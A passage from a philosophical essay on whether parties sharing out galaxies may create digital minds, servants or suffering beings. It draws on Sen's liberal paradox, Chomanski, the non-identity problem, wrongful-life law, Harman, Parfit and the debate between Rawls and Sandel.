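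Sen combines a very weak version of this freedom with the Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better for society than another if everyone prefers it. Economists normally take this principle for granted (*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, 2000). Sen proved that if at least two people each have the final say over even one private matter, no way of ranking outcomes can respect both their freedom and the Pareto principle for every set of preferences people might have.

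His own example, which Econlib retells, concerns a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The same thing can happen between galaxies. Suppose the Ascetics and the Revellers have a galaxy each, and there is only enough of some rare material to build one amusement park. The Ascetics would prefer no park, but if there must be one, they want it in their own galaxy, where they can keep the Revellers out. The Revellers would most like it to be in the Ascetics' galaxy, because they think it might do the Ascetics some good. Their second choice is to have it in their own galaxy.

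| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascetics | No park | Park in the Ascetics' galaxy | Park in the Revellers' galaxy |
| Revellers | Park in the Ascetics' galaxy | Park in the Revellers' galaxy | No park |

We can now compare the options two at a time:

1. Whether the Ascetics have a park at home is their own business, and they would rather not. So no park is better than a park in the Ascetics' galaxy.
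2. Both parties would rather have the park in the Ascetics' galaxy than in the Revellers' galaxy. So, by the Pareto principle, a park in the Ascetics' galaxy is better than one in the Revellers' galaxy.
3. Whether the Revellers have a park at home is their own business, and they want one. So a park in the Revellers' galaxy is better than no park.

These rankings form a circle, so whatever the parties do, another option is better. If each simply exercises its rights, the Revellers build the park at home, though both parties would prefer a park in the Ascetics' galaxy.

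One way to break the circle is to discard meddling preferences and count only what each party wants for its own galaxy. The parties agree at step 2 only because the Ascetics want to spoil the Revellers' fun and the Revellers want to improve the Ascetics. Without those preferences, the Revellers prefer a park at home to one next door, and the unanimous preference disappears. The Revellers get their park, the Ascetics have none, and a liberal may feel that nothing has gone wrong. This solution is appealing for a live-and-let-live settlement, where the parties have strong opinions about one another's galaxies but have agreed not to act on them.

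Suppose the Revellers want to create a million conscious gladiators instead of a park, and the Ascetics object because the gladiators will suffer. The Ascetics' objection is also a preference about what happens in someone else's galaxy. If the parties discard it along with the Ascetics' opinions about amusement parks, the Revellers may create the gladiators.

The two objections concern different people's interests. The table has a row for everyone whose preferences count, but none for the gladiators. If they had one, they would presumably rank being made to fight below being left in peace. (How they would rank never existing is harder to say, and belongs to the non-identity problem.) With that row included, the Ascetics would only be reporting a preference that already counted. Similarly, people who call the police about screams from the house next door are reporting possible harm to someone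 inside, rather than objecting to their neighbour's tastes.

We could find out which kind of objection the Ascetics have by asking what would satisfy them. They object for the gladiators' sake if they would stop on learning that the gladiators feel no pain and enjoy their lives, and for their own sake if they would still object because fighting for show is vulgar. The test is imperfect because the Revellers might have designed the gladiators to enjoy being hurt, and the Ascetics might reasonably worry about that too.

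Defenders of non-interference can reasonably reply that meddlers have very often claimed to speak for someone else. Mill traced all religious persecution to the idea that "it is one man's duty that another should be religious", and many persecutors believed they were saving souls. But heretics could speak and told their persecutors to stop, while the gladiators may have no way to tell anyone anything. This history is a reason to demand good evidence from people who claim to speak for a created being, and to listen to the being itself when it can answer, but not a reason to leave the gladiators out of the table.

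Others have tried to escape Sen's paradox by limiting the rights instead of the preferences, so that nobody has the final say over a choice that badly hurts someone else. If each gladiator counts as someone else, the Revellers would then keep their park but lose the gladiators.

### Wrongs that the law should permit

It is possible to accept that created beings count, and that their makers sometimes wrong them, and still oppose using force. Bartlomiej Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues for this combination. He imagines artificial persons with the moral status of humans, whose strongest desire is to serve people. The desire is about as strong as hunger or thirst, so they can overcome it only with great effort, and satisfying it makes them very happy. They are never asked to do anything immoral. Chomanski thinks it may well be wrong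 to make such servants, but offers a simple argument against making it a crime:

1. The only purpose of criminal law is to prevent harm to other people.
2. Bringing willing servants into existence harms neither them nor anyone else.
3. So the law should not make it a crime to bring them into existence.

Premise 2 relies on the non-identity problem, since the servants would not otherwise have existed and their lives are worth living. But Chomanski spends most of the article arguing that the conclusion is true even if one or both of the premises are false. He imagines cases in which a private citizen uses force against someone who commits a similar wrong, and asks whether the force seems excessive. If it does, he thinks criminal punishment would be excessive too, because the state would also be using threats and violence.

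In the first case, a philosophy professor wants a gifted student to carry on his work. When she asks him about careers, he deliberately doesn't mention that people like her have been very happy in law, business and journalism. She leaves with an overwhelming desire to become a philosopher. The professor has been manipulative, but if a man called Clancy locks him in a utility closet in response, Clancy has plainly gone too far.

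Chomanski admits that force might be justified if the professor had slipped a mind-control pill into the student's water. But he thinks this is a poor comparison, because the pill overrides values the student already has, while an artificial person has no values until someone programs them in. A closer case is a student who arrives with no idea what she wants, and whom the professor gradually teaches to love argument and tolerate "turgid prose" until graduate school is the obvious choice. In the last version, the professor steers a brilliant student towards mediocre graduate programmes, where he will be happy but achieve less than he could have. Chomanski thinks Clancy should leave the professor alone in these two cases as well.

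The next cases are for people who think the law may punish immorality even when it harms no one. Old McDonald and his wife Wendy have a son, Ronald, only so that he will work on their farm, and raise him to be obedient. They would grudgingly let him leave if he insisted. In one version, their neighbour Denny kidnaps Ronald to give him a better upbringing. In another, she locks his parents in her barn for a year. Chomanski thinks both acts are wrong, even if the parents used genetic engineering to make Ronald obedient and fond of farm work. He reaches the same verdict about interfering with Edna, a miserable schoolteacher whose example puts able children off going to college.

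Chomanski describes a commune that teaches its children to ignore their own property rights, and a convent where nuns bring up abandoned babies to disregard their own interests and put everyone else's needs first. The convent's children may leave when they grow up, but most will remain servile for a long time. Rand, who believes in the virtue of selfishness, breaks into both places, locks the leaders in cages and gives the children to families she approves of. Chomanski thinks she has hardly any justification. She could have written books against the nuns, and the neighbours could have refused to deal with them. If the convent received public money, the state could have withdrawn it.

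Children are said to have a right to an open future, meaning a right to grow up with a real choice of lives, and someone might object that the maker of a servant violates this right. Chomanski replies that people don't want the state to use force to protect every right children have. A United Nations convention gives children freedom of expression, but nobody expects the police to punish a parent who says "shut up and do your homework". He also notes that Joel Feinberg's defense of the right to an open future relied on newborns already having a temperament of their own. An artificial person may have no temperament except the one its designers chose.

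Chomanski thinks extreme servility may be an exception. His examples, taken from Schwitzgebel and Garza, are a cow engineered to want to be eaten and a robot servant who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. He thinks people will disagree about whether force is justified in such cases, and that no law could draw the line precisely. If a law banned making a butler who would die to spare his owner a one per cent loss of welfare, it would be unclear whether it should also ban one who would die to prevent a loss of ten or fifty per cent. He suggests a deliberately vague law against engineering beings with "grossly inadequate" self-respect, which different communities could interpret differently.

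That suggestion may work for towns within one country. But if galaxies were divided among communities, the community that made the servants would also interpret the law. A community that wanted the most servile servants could then decide for itself how much servility the law allowed.

In most of the cases, Clancy, Denny and Rand also look ridiculous because the victims can leave and nothing very bad happens to them. The student can drop out of graduate school, Ronald can leave the farm, and Edna's former pupils are mostly satisfied with their lives. If the McDonalds chained Ronald up in the barn whenever he tried to go, Denny would seem justified in breaking in with bolt cutters. If the professor were torturing his student, few people would object to the utility closet. These changes leave the setting just as private as before, so force must have seemed excessive in the original cases because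 the wrong was mild or because the victims could leave.

The comparison with kidnapping also makes legal bans look harsher than they are. Clancy acts alone, without a warning or a trial. Chomanski replies that Clancy would be no better as a police chief, and that even a ban on advising students would end in a kidnapping if the professor kept defying it. But the same is true of every law. A butcher who sells rotten meat and ignores every fine will eventually be jailed, and people can support food inspection without wanting him jailed for a first offence. When Sarah Prince let her niece offer magazines in the street, Massachusetts fined her and did not have to lock her up.

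Chomanski's distinction between the pill and the program also has the strange consequence that the more of a mind its maker designs, the less there is for the maker to override. An engineer who chose a servant's every desire would have interfered with nothing, and so much less than a parent who overruled a stubborn child. Schwitzgebel and Garza draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that such control increases what a maker owes.

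Despite these objections, Chomanski has an important point that a party's neighbours may be right that it wrongs the beings it creates, yet have no right to use force against it. This is especially plausible when the beings live well and the complaint is that their makers gave them narrow ambitions or too little education. His cases therefore count against using force to impose a high minimum standard, but they give little support to tolerating torment, because none of them involves torment.

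### The aliens who eat their children

Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) depicts aliens who torment their own children. In its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human spaceship meets an alien one and receives a huge archive of the aliens' culture. The humans learn from it that each alien parent may have a hundred children and that the adults eat about ninety-nine of them. "Babies" is a poor translation, because the children can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them.

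The aliens began eating their children when there was not enough food for all of the young. Later they could have changed their biology to have only one child each, but they chose not to. They love their children, and see the sacrifice as the central truth of life. Their word for "good" means "to eat children". They are also peaceful among themselves and friendly to the humans, at least at first. When the humans didn't open fire, the aliens seem to have concluded that the humans were decent and so must eat their children too.

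Much of the case for non-interference applies to the aliens. They act from conscience, on their own worlds, and have lived this way since long before they met humans. Persuasion could be disastrous, because they have no concept of forgiveness, and the crew's expert on alien psychology thinks they would exterminate themselves if they came to see eating their children as a great wrong. They could also make the humans' complaint in reverse, since in some of their own science fiction, heroes have to wipe out monsters who don't eat their children.

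But the aliens don't meet the conditions Mill set for tolerating the Mormons. The children can't leave, and they ask for help, though only the adults about to eat them can hear. In the story, the humans decide to intervene by force. Carlsmith notes that the humans also look for ways to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture.

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay proposes a different way to avoid war: humans and aliens should each live in their own way, with both sides getting as much of what they want as possible. This can work only if neither side's values extend to everything everywhere. Humans could still care about child abuse, but they would have to limit that concern, for example to human children. The commenter admits that this contradicts the story, in which both sides care about all children.

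The proposal could bring a more stable peace than grudging toleration, under which neighbours who are only holding back may attack once they become strong enough. They would have no reason to attack if they had stopped caring. The aliens would also have to stop minding that human children are not eaten.

The commenter also thinks it an advantage that such a bargain has to deal only with "the parties in the conflict, not other parties". But the aliens' children are not parties to the bargain, and they have the most to lose from it. To accept it sincerely, the humans would have to change their minds about why child abuse is wrong. Most people think it is wrong because of what it does to the child, and an alien child who screams as an adult eats it is suffering whatever its species. If the humans came to think that only their own children's pain mattered, they would have nothing left to object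 to, and so would no longer be practising toleration.

Humans could instead go on caring about the aliens' children and promise not to fight. This would be harder to live with than learning to care only about human children, and it would save no more of the aliens' children while the promise lasted and the aliens kept eating them. But if the aliens one day offered to hand their children over, humans who still cared would send every ship they had, while humans who had stopped caring would see no reason to go.

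## What the harm principle forbids when an act creates the one it affects

A defender of live-and-let-live settlements might think that Mill's harm principle already gives us grounds to object to the aliens eating children, since a child is someone other than the adult who eats it. On this view, the limit of toleration is still harm to others when parties start creating beings, because a created being is one of those others from the moment it exists.

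Mill applied the harm principle to creating someone too, and called it "a crime against that being" if the being would lack "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". Many European countries then forbade couples to marry until they showed that they could support a family, and Mill thought that even these laws did not violate the couples' liberty.

If Mill was right that creating someone can be a crime against them, parties who already accept the harm principle need no further agreement about created beings. But it is hard to explain how the act can be a crime against someone who would otherwise never have existed.

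### Harm after creation

Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, writes that he had to decide what "harm" meant in Mill's principle before he could criticise it. On his comparative account, an act harms someone only if it leaves her interests in a worse state than they would otherwise have been in. He describes a boy who falls from a cliff towards certain death on the rocks, but touches a live wire on the way down and dies at once. The electric company was negligent, but it shortened his life by only about a second, so it harmed him very little.

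By this test, a party that creates a mind and then tortures it clearly harms that mind. The mind already exists, and would be better off if its maker left it alone. The same is true of the aliens' children, and of the gladiators when the Revellers send them out to fight. A neighbour can object to any of these acts on the ordinary harm principle alone.

The principle can also cover acts done before the victim exists. *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (Steinbock and McClamrock, 1994) uses Feinberg's example of a careless driver who runs over a pregnant woman, causing her child to be born disabled. The driver has harmed the child, who would otherwise have been born healthy.

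The philosopher Jeff McMahan compares two negligent doctors. One prescribes a pregnant woman a drug that damages her unborn child's brain. The other bungles a couple's genetic screening, and they conceive a child with a cognitive disability. If he had screened them properly, they would have used in vitro fertilisation with a different egg, and so had a different child. The doctors may have been equally careless and the children may be equally disabled, but only the first child would have been healthy if the doctor had done his job.

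A party's engineers can be in the position of either doctor. Suppose a digital mind has a painful fault that the engineers could remove in an afternoon. If they leave it, the mind is worse off than if they had done what they should, which is the comparison Feinberg comes to prefer. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, similarly considers children whose lives are not worth living at first but whose condition other people can improve. Cases are harder when the only way to spare a particular being its suffering would have been never to create it.

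### The non-identity problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes several such cases, many of them from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In one, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. The problem arises in steps:

1. Because she is so young, she gives her child a bad start in life.
2. If she had waited several years, she would have conceived from a different egg, and so had a different child.
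3. The only alternative for this child was therefore never to exist.
4. The child's life is worth living, so the girl has not made the child worse off.
5. An act is wrong only if it is bad for someone, and we can suppose that her decision is bad for nobody else.
6. So her decision was not wrong.

Most people think she should have waited, and many would say for the child's sake. But each step looks reasonable, including the fifth, which Parfit expressed as "what is bad must be bad for someone".

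The problem also affects whole societies. Suppose a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after two hundred years none of the people who inherit the depleted planet would have been born under a policy of conservation. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have existed even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

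In a case from Gregory Kavka, a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and sell it at birth as a slave to a wealthy man for $50,000. The child suffers, but its life is worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have conceived a different child at another time, or none at all, so signing it does not seem to have made this child worse off.

But the non-identity problem covers only the decision to sign and conceive. The wealthy man harms the child in the ordinary way every day he keeps it, since the child would be better off if he freed it. The couple also harm it if they hand it over when they could have kept it. Likewise, if a party plans to breed slaves in its galaxy, its neighbours can show that carrying out the plan would harm the slaves, even if they can't show that the plan itself harms anyone.

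### Three possible minds

Imagine that a party has enough hardware to run one mind and can choose among three designs. Nobody can really measure welfare this precisely, but suppose that a life above zero is worth living and a life below zero is not. All three minds would enjoy the same things to the same degree, and they would differ in how much pain they felt:

- A has no pain, and a welfare of 60.
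- B has a fault that causes it pain for several hours a day, which brings its welfare down to 10.
- C has a worse fault, and its pain outweighs everything it enjoys. Its welfare is −20.

Suppose also that A, B and C would be three different beings, and that repairing B or C later would in effect replace it with someone else.

The party creates B. On the comparative account it has not harmed B, because if it had chosen A, B would not have had a welfare of 60. There would have been no B. The party could have made a mind with six times the welfare on the same hardware, and chose not to, but B cannot complain that this left it worse off. (Chomanski's argument that nobody is harmed when engineers create willing servants relies on the same reasoning.)

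David Boonin accepts this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks such choices are not wrong as long as the life is no worse than no life at all. In ordinary cases, a person whose actions leave someone badly off has usually made them worse off. Boonin thinks we find it hard to keep in mind that cases like B's are different, so we mistakenly judge these choices to be wrong. The encyclopedia replies that philosophers have clearly understood the difference since Parfit, and many still feel strongly that such choices are wrong. If Boonin is right, a party may fill its galaxy with minds like B, and the neighbours can object only to what it does to those minds afterwards.

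B could have a complaint if A and B were the same being. Some philosophers think that a child conceived at another time, from another egg and sperm, could still have been the same child. This is hard to believe of human beings. It is hard to see, for example, how your father's first child could have been you if he had never met your mother. It is easier to believe of designed minds. If the files for A and B differed in a single setting, B might say that its maker could have created it without the pain, and the comparative account would then count it as harmed. So makers who can vary a mind's condition while keeping it the same mind can rely less on the non-identity problem as a defence than human parents can.

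### Comparing a life with nothing

To say that the party made C worse off, we have to compare C's life with there being no C. Someone who never exists has no welfare, whereas zero is the welfare of someone whose life contains as much good as bad. So although creating C looks easier to condemn because −20 is less than zero, that doesn't show that the party made C worse off.

David Heyd thinks it makes no sense to compare existing with never existing, and concludes that creating someone can't harm them, however terrible their life is. He places such choices outside ordinary right and wrong, so he doesn't call them permissible either. Bradley (2013), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues instead that people can harm or benefit someone by bringing them into existence. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, raises puzzles for those who reject the comparison, including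 how much a chance of never existing is worth to an individual.

Steinbock and McClamrock suggest a way to avoid this difficulty. When people say that a patient would be "better off dead", they mean that his life has become so terrible that it is no longer a good to him. They are not comparing his condition now with his condition after death, since he won't be in any condition then. We could say in the same sense that C would be better off uncreated.

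For a being that cannot judge its own life, Feinberg imagines a representative concerned only with its interests. The representative should choose non-existence if the being's condition is certain to defeat any interests it might have. Steinbock and McClamrock point out that very few lives are that bad. They think the test applies only to a child who has chronic pain and a cognitive disability so severe that the child could never develop interests to make up for the pain. It would not cover a child born into slavery, or one very likely to starve to death in its first years.

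C might not pass this test either. Its life is bad on the whole, but it enjoys as many things as A does, so its condition doesn't defeat all of its interests. A settlement that used Feinberg's test as its rule about creation might therefore allow a party to make minds whose lives were not worth living, as long as they had some pleasures.

### Wrongful-life suits

Courts have had to decide whether a life can be an injury. In a wrongful-life suit, a child sues someone whose negligence led to its birth, often a doctor or laboratory that failed to warn the parents about a genetic disorder. The parents may have their own claim for the costs and distress, but the child claims that the defendant injured it by causing it to exist.

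In an early case, *Zepeda v. Zepeda* (1963), a son sued his father for causing him to be born outside marriage. The Illinois court worried that others would sue next, such as people born of a certain colour, into a large and destitute family, or to a parent with "an unsavory reputation". In a similar case in New York, *Williams v. State* (1966), Judge Keating thought it impossible to choose between such a life and no life. Feinberg thinks this overstates the difficulty, since being born outside marriage in modern America is clearly better than never existing.

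*Curlender v. Bio-Science Laboratories* (1980) was a much more serious case. Shauna Curlender, who had Tay-Sachs disease, sued the laboratory that had tested her parents. A child with this disease usually seems healthy for six to eight months and then starts to deteriorate. By eighteen months she is likely to be paralysed and blind, and she may spend her last years in a vegetative state.

Shauna sued for damages for the 72.6 years of life she would lose, the difference between the 76.6 years that white girls could expect on average and the four years that children with her disease could expect. Feinberg points out that this calculation is mistaken because, if the laboratory had done its job, her parents would not have conceived her. The California court allowed her to claim for her suffering but rejected the claim for the lost years.

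Most courts have refused to let the child sue. Negligence law requires the defendant to have made the plaintiff worse off, and most children in these cases have lives worth living, or could have them with enough help. According to Feinberg, judges in many of the cases complained that the question was too difficult for them and belonged to philosophers and theologians.

When a court rejects the child's claim, the parents can often still sue because the doctor has harmed them too, and this gives doctors a reason to be careful. Such a rule would protect created minds less, because if a party deliberately made B or C, nobody else in its galaxy would have suffered a loss that a court could recognise.

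### Harm without being worse off

Some philosophers reject the comparison instead. Seana Shiffrin imagines someone dropping gold bars from the sky as gifts, one of which hits you on the head. The gold may leave you better off on balance, but whoever dropped it has still harmed you.

Shiffrin's argument also depends on consent. A surgeon may cut open an unconscious patient to save his life, because this prevents a worse harm, but she needs his consent if the surgery would only make an already good life better. A being that doesn't exist is in no danger, so creating it is more like dropping the gold bar than saving the patient. On this view, the party harms B by giving it a life with hours of daily pain, and B's pleasures don't excuse this because B never agreed to the exchange.

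This protects B well, but it also casts doubt on ordinary parents, whose children all suffer to some extent without having agreed to it. Shiffrin thinks having children is less innocent than people suppose, but she does not conclude that it is always wrong. Of the three minds, only A clearly escapes the objection, because it feels no pain.

Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, tries to explain why creating B is wrong without objecting so broadly to creation. On her account, an act harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not otherwise have existed. By this definition, a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient, but the operation is permissible because leaving the appendix in would be worse for the patient.

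Harman gives the example of a man whose imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding of life so much that he was better off overall. He values what he gained and does not wish that the Nazis had never imprisoned him. They still harmed and wronged him terribly, and would have done so even if they had foreseen that he would benefit. Harman concludes that an act's benefits can be larger than its harms without justifying them.

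Harman thinks causing harm is wrong when an alternative offers similar benefits without similar harms. She can therefore object to creating B, even though B will enjoy many things, because A would have enjoyed the same things without the pain. The inconvenience of choosing a different design is nowhere near enough to justify B's pain.

If A were impossible, the choice would be between creating B and creating no one. Harman compares two women, Tammy and Patty. Tammy has a temporary condition that would make any child she conceives now deaf. If she waits two months, she can have a hearing child. Patty's condition is permanent, so any child she has will be deaf. Harman counts deafness as a harm, which many deaf people would dispute. She thinks Tammy acts wrongly by not waiting, and that Patty has a much better excuse because her only alternative is to have no child.

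Parfit had objected that the two women do the same thing to their children, so the harm can't explain why Tammy's choice is worse. Harman replies that harm makes an act wrong only when nothing outweighs it, and that Patty has more to weigh against the harm than Tammy does.

In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman calls cases like Patty's the hard cases because refraining would not benefit anyone else. Her earlier article suggests that creating someone who will suffer serious harm can be permissible if the alternative is tragic, such as human extinction. Most people would not think it tragic to leave a computer switched off, but a total utilitarian might, because a life worth living would be lost. A total utilitarian would consider leaving a galaxy empty an even greater loss.

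The disagreement becomes sharper when the numbers differ. Suppose a party can create either a thousand minds like A or a million like B. The thousand would have a total welfare of 60,000 and the million a total of 10 million, so a total utilitarian should create the million. Harman argues that when a policy would injure some future people but allow many more to exist, the extra benefits do not make the injuries permissible. By the same reasoning, the party should create the thousand.

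Harman's account might still allow a party to create minds with very few pleasures. Suppose D feels no pain but has so few pleasures that its welfare is also 10. Harman thinks we have strong reasons to create the least seriously harmed child we can, and only weaker reasons to create the happiest, so choosing D over A would probably be permissible. D might have a complaint if its limitations counted as a deformity. But Harman judges deformity by what is healthy and normal for an organism's species, and D may have neither a body nor a species.

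### Rights and minimum standards

Perhaps a maker can wrong a being without harming it. James Woodward gives the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the agent has saved Smith's life, but the agent has still violated Smith's rights. Similarly, the couple in Kavka's case may violate their child's right not to be a slave, even though they have not made the child worse off.

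The article *Wrongful Life* sets out this kind of argument in general terms. I violate a child's right to something if I knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she can't enjoy it. If I create a child even though I know she will be unable to enjoy it, I put her in such a situation and so violate her right.

Whether the party may create B then depends on which rights B has. Woodward thinks future people have a right against policies that their makers know will cause deaths, injuries or poisoning, if a safer policy is available and nothing important justifies the risk. A similar right against avoidable pain would forbid creating B when A was available. Harman complains that Woodward chooses his rights to fit the verdicts he wants. Woodward thinks nobody has a right against an amputation that saves their life, but he doesn't explain why people have a right against pollution when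 they would never have lived without it.

Parfit doubted that such rights matter much if the people who hold them are glad to be alive. An unconscious patient who needs heart surgery has a right not to be cut open, but we assume he would waive it. B might waive its right too. If an enslaved couple who cannot escape have a child, they put it in a situation where it can't enjoy its freedom, because it is certain to be a slave, but few people would blame them.

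One answer is that the couple who sign the contract exploit their child, while the enslaved couple do not. This would help explain what is wrong with creating beings to work for their makers' profit. It would give less protection to beings made carelessly, or out of a sincere belief that the world needed more minds.

Steinbock and McClamrock propose as a minimum standard that people should try not to have children unless they can give them a decent chance of a good life. They think creating a child with "the deck stacked against them" is unfair to the child. Mill held a similar view. Steinbock and McClamrock argue that creating the child can be unfair even if the child is glad to be alive. Similarly, a district attorney who frames you for a crime to advance his career has treated you unfairly, even if you win your appeal, become rich and famous by writing a book about it, and are delighted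 with how things turned out.

If the minimum were a welfare of 20, the party would wrong B by creating it, even if the party could not have created anyone better off. It would also wrong D, whose life is dull but painless. But if the minimum were 5, the party would be allowed to create B even when it could have created A, who would be better off. The minimum therefore has to be fairly high to forbid what Harman's account forbids.

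Steinbock and McClamrock admit that people will disagree about how good a life has to be. They discuss Huntington's disease. Its symptoms usually begin between the ages of 35 and 50, and it kills over fifteen or twenty years. Some philosophers think that people at high risk of passing it on should not have children. The singer Arlo Guthrie had an even chance of inheriting the disease from his father, and had children anyway. Steinbock and McClamrock imagine him reasoning that his own life had been very good, and that he would not regret having been born even if he turned out to have the disease.

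These views make it easier to say that a maker has wronged B, but it is less clear that they make the harm principle apply. On Feinberg's definition, a harm must both wrong someone and set back her interests, so a wrong that leaves her no worse off meets only the first condition. Woodward says that violating a right can itself be a harm. This would let Mill's principle forbid the creation of B, but only by broadening the meaning of "harm". The parties would then have to agree on a list of rights before they knew what the principle forbade.

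### Wrongs without victims

Parfit looked for a solution that doesn't depend on harm. He thought some moral reasons are impersonal, meaning that one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody. On this view, a world with A is better than one with B because A would be much better off, so the party has a reason to choose A whether or not choosing B would harm anyone.

Feinberg was drawn to a similar conclusion, although he had spent years working out what the harm principle required. He discusses a woman whose doctor warns her that any child she conceives during a temporary illness will have a disability. She ignores the warning and has a son with a withered arm, who is glad to be alive. Feinberg thinks she acted wrongly but did not harm or wrong her son, and that we should blame her for "wantonly introducing a certain evil into the world".

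This conflicted with Feinberg's view that nobody should be liable without a victim whom they have harmed and wronged. When Feinberg presented the article at a conference, the philosopher Wayne Sumner suggested a solution. Feinberg could say that the woman harmed her son because the boy was worse off than the child she would otherwise have had. Feinberg found this attractive because the wrong would then have a victim. But he could also sympathise with the mother if she asked what another child's arm had to do with whether she had harmed her son. He left the question open, and admitted that for the moment he had chosen the ordinary meaning of "harm" over the purity of his liberalism.

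If the parties to a settlement may use force to prevent an outcome that is worse for nobody, it's hard to see why they should tolerate Carlsmith's paperclip lovers. A total utilitarian thinks that a galaxy of paperclips is worse than a galaxy of minds like B, which is itself worse than a galaxy of minds like A. If the party that creates B may be stopped because it could have produced a better outcome, the party that creates no one may be stopped for the same reason.

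Some philosophers have proposed a narrower principle, which applies only when one being would take another's place. You don't have to create anyone, but if you are going to, and could create someone better off instead, you should create the one who would be better off. This rule permits the paperclips, and it requires the party with room for one mind to choose A over B. But it can also forbid creating a being whose life would be good, because it compares that being only with its possible replacements. If a neighbour discovered a design with a welfare of 70, creating A would become wrong too.

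## Whether neutral rules can say who counts and which lives are acceptable

To forbid minds like B, the parties to a settlement need an agreed way to tell how well a mind's life is going, and they may not have one. Suppose one party wants to fill its galaxy with minds that do nothing but praise God. A second party, made up of total utilitarians, wants vast numbers of small euphoric minds, and a third wants people much like those alive today. The third party thinks the worshippers would be brainwashed. The religious party thinks the third party's children would grow up cut off from the only thing that matters. The utilitarians think the other two parties are wasting stars on mediocre lives.

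### The case for neutral rules

The third party may propose a rule that every created mind must be able to question its beliefs. The religious party will see this as forcing one contested idea of a good life on everyone. It can ask whether the third party would accept a rule that every created mind must be able to know God. Each party joined the settlement to avoid living by the others' ideals, and those ideals include views about which beings to create as much as views about how to worship.

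A party can accept this and still believe that its neighbours are badly wrong. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel points out that the American Civil Liberties Union is usually glad to defend Nazis who want to demonstrate. Most of its supporters presumably think it is wrong to be a Nazi, and wrong for Nazis to march in Skokie, an Illinois town where many Holocaust survivors lived, but they don't want the state to stop everything they think is wrong.

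The best-known defender of this kind of restraint is John Rawls. In his review *Religion and Political Life*, the theologian David Hollenbach explains that Rawls traced liberal institutions back to Europe's wars of religion. Catholics and Protestants first accepted toleration as a truce, and each side still thought its prince should suppress the other if he could. Rawls thought people later found a more stable basis for living together, in a limited set of political principles that each group could endorse for its own reasons. He wanted to keep religious and philosophical doctrines out of arguments about those principles because he thought the doctrines were too important and politics had no way to settle them, not because he thought they were false.

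This position has some historical support when it comes to creating new people. In the twentieth century, more than thirty American states passed laws for sterilising people whom officials considered unfit to have children, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. The officials were confident in their view of which lives were acceptable, so a party has reason to worry when its neighbours discuss minimum standards for the beings it creates.

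So the parties might agree to rules about borders and invasions, but not about which beings anyone may make or how those beings should live. Such an agreement would treat a galaxy of worshippers, a galaxy of euphoric minds and a galaxy of paperclips alike, as ways for an owner to use its property. But the worshippers and the euphoric minds are property only if they don't count morally.

### Setting the question of status aside

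The long debate over whether the law can avoid taking a position on who counts has mostly been about abortion. A common liberal argument is that because citizens disagree deeply about whether a fetus is a person, the law should not take sides and should let each woman decide for herself. The philosopher Michael Sandel criticised this argument in 1989 and again in a review of Rawls's book *Political Liberalism* (Sandel 1994). In the review, he argues that whether it is reasonable to set the question aside depends on the answer to it. If the Catholic Church is right that abortion is morally equivalent to murder, he argues, someone who still put toleration and women's equality first would have to explain why they justified about 1.5 million deaths a year, much as a general has to justify civilian deaths in a war.

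Sandel does not oppose a right to abortion, but he thinks its defenders have to show that aborting a fetus fairly early in its development is different from killing a child. He believes they can show this, but he doesn't think they can defend the right without discussing the question.

Sandel compares the liberal position on abortion with that of Stephen Douglas, whose defence of local self-government Lincoln had attacked at Peoria. When the two debated again in 1858, Douglas claimed not to care whether slavery was "voted up or voted down". Lincoln replied that nobody could consistently say this about something he thought was wrong. Sandel notes one difference, that liberals leave abortion to each woman, whereas Douglas left slavery to each territory. A live-and-let-live settlement is closer to Douglas's position, because it leaves the status of a created mind to whoever rules its galaxy.

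A follower of Rawls could answer that slavery is an easy case, since modern democracies share the idea that all citizens are free and equal. Sandel replies that this would not have helped in 1858. The Constitution then required the return of fugitive slaves and counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when allotting seats in Congress, and the Supreme Court had recently ruled that black Americans were not citizens. Anyone relying only on ideas Americans already shared would have struggled to explain why Lincoln was right. The parties to a settlement would have the same difficulty with a new kind of mind, because their shared ideas would all date from before it existed.

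Nagel has conceded part of Sandel's point. In a passage Rose quotes in *Abortion and Public Reason*, Nagel considers someone truly convinced that abortion is as bad as killing a child. Nagel says that equal respect for fellow citizens may not persuade this person to refrain from imposing that view on them, and that the liberal argument would then have "reached its limit".

Rawls discussed abortion in a much-criticized footnote. He named three political values that bear on it: due respect for human life, the orderly reproduction of society over time, and the equality of women. He thought any reasonable balance of the three would give a woman a qualified right to end a pregnancy in the first three months. He later said the footnote expressed his opinion and was not an argument for it.

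*Abortion, Marriage and Cognate Problems* (Laborde 2018) describes the philosopher Matthew Kramer's objection to this sort of balancing. If it is reasonable to believe that a fetus is a person, someone who believes it can no more accept a compromise over the fetus's life than over anyone else's. Kramer also thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the belief as merely religious. The philosopher John Finnis, for example, defends it by arguing that a human being is the same organism from conception onwards.

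Williams (2016) argues in *Public Reason and Prenatal Moral Status* that people who reason as Rawls recommends could decide about abortion very easily, whereas critics usually complain that they could not decide at all. The political values they may appeal to require respect only for persons, understood as free and equal citizens, and a fetus is not a person in that sense. They would therefore have nothing on the fetus's side to weigh against the woman's interest in controlling her body, and would have to allow abortion with little or no restriction until birth. Williams thinks this is a reason to object to Rawls's method.

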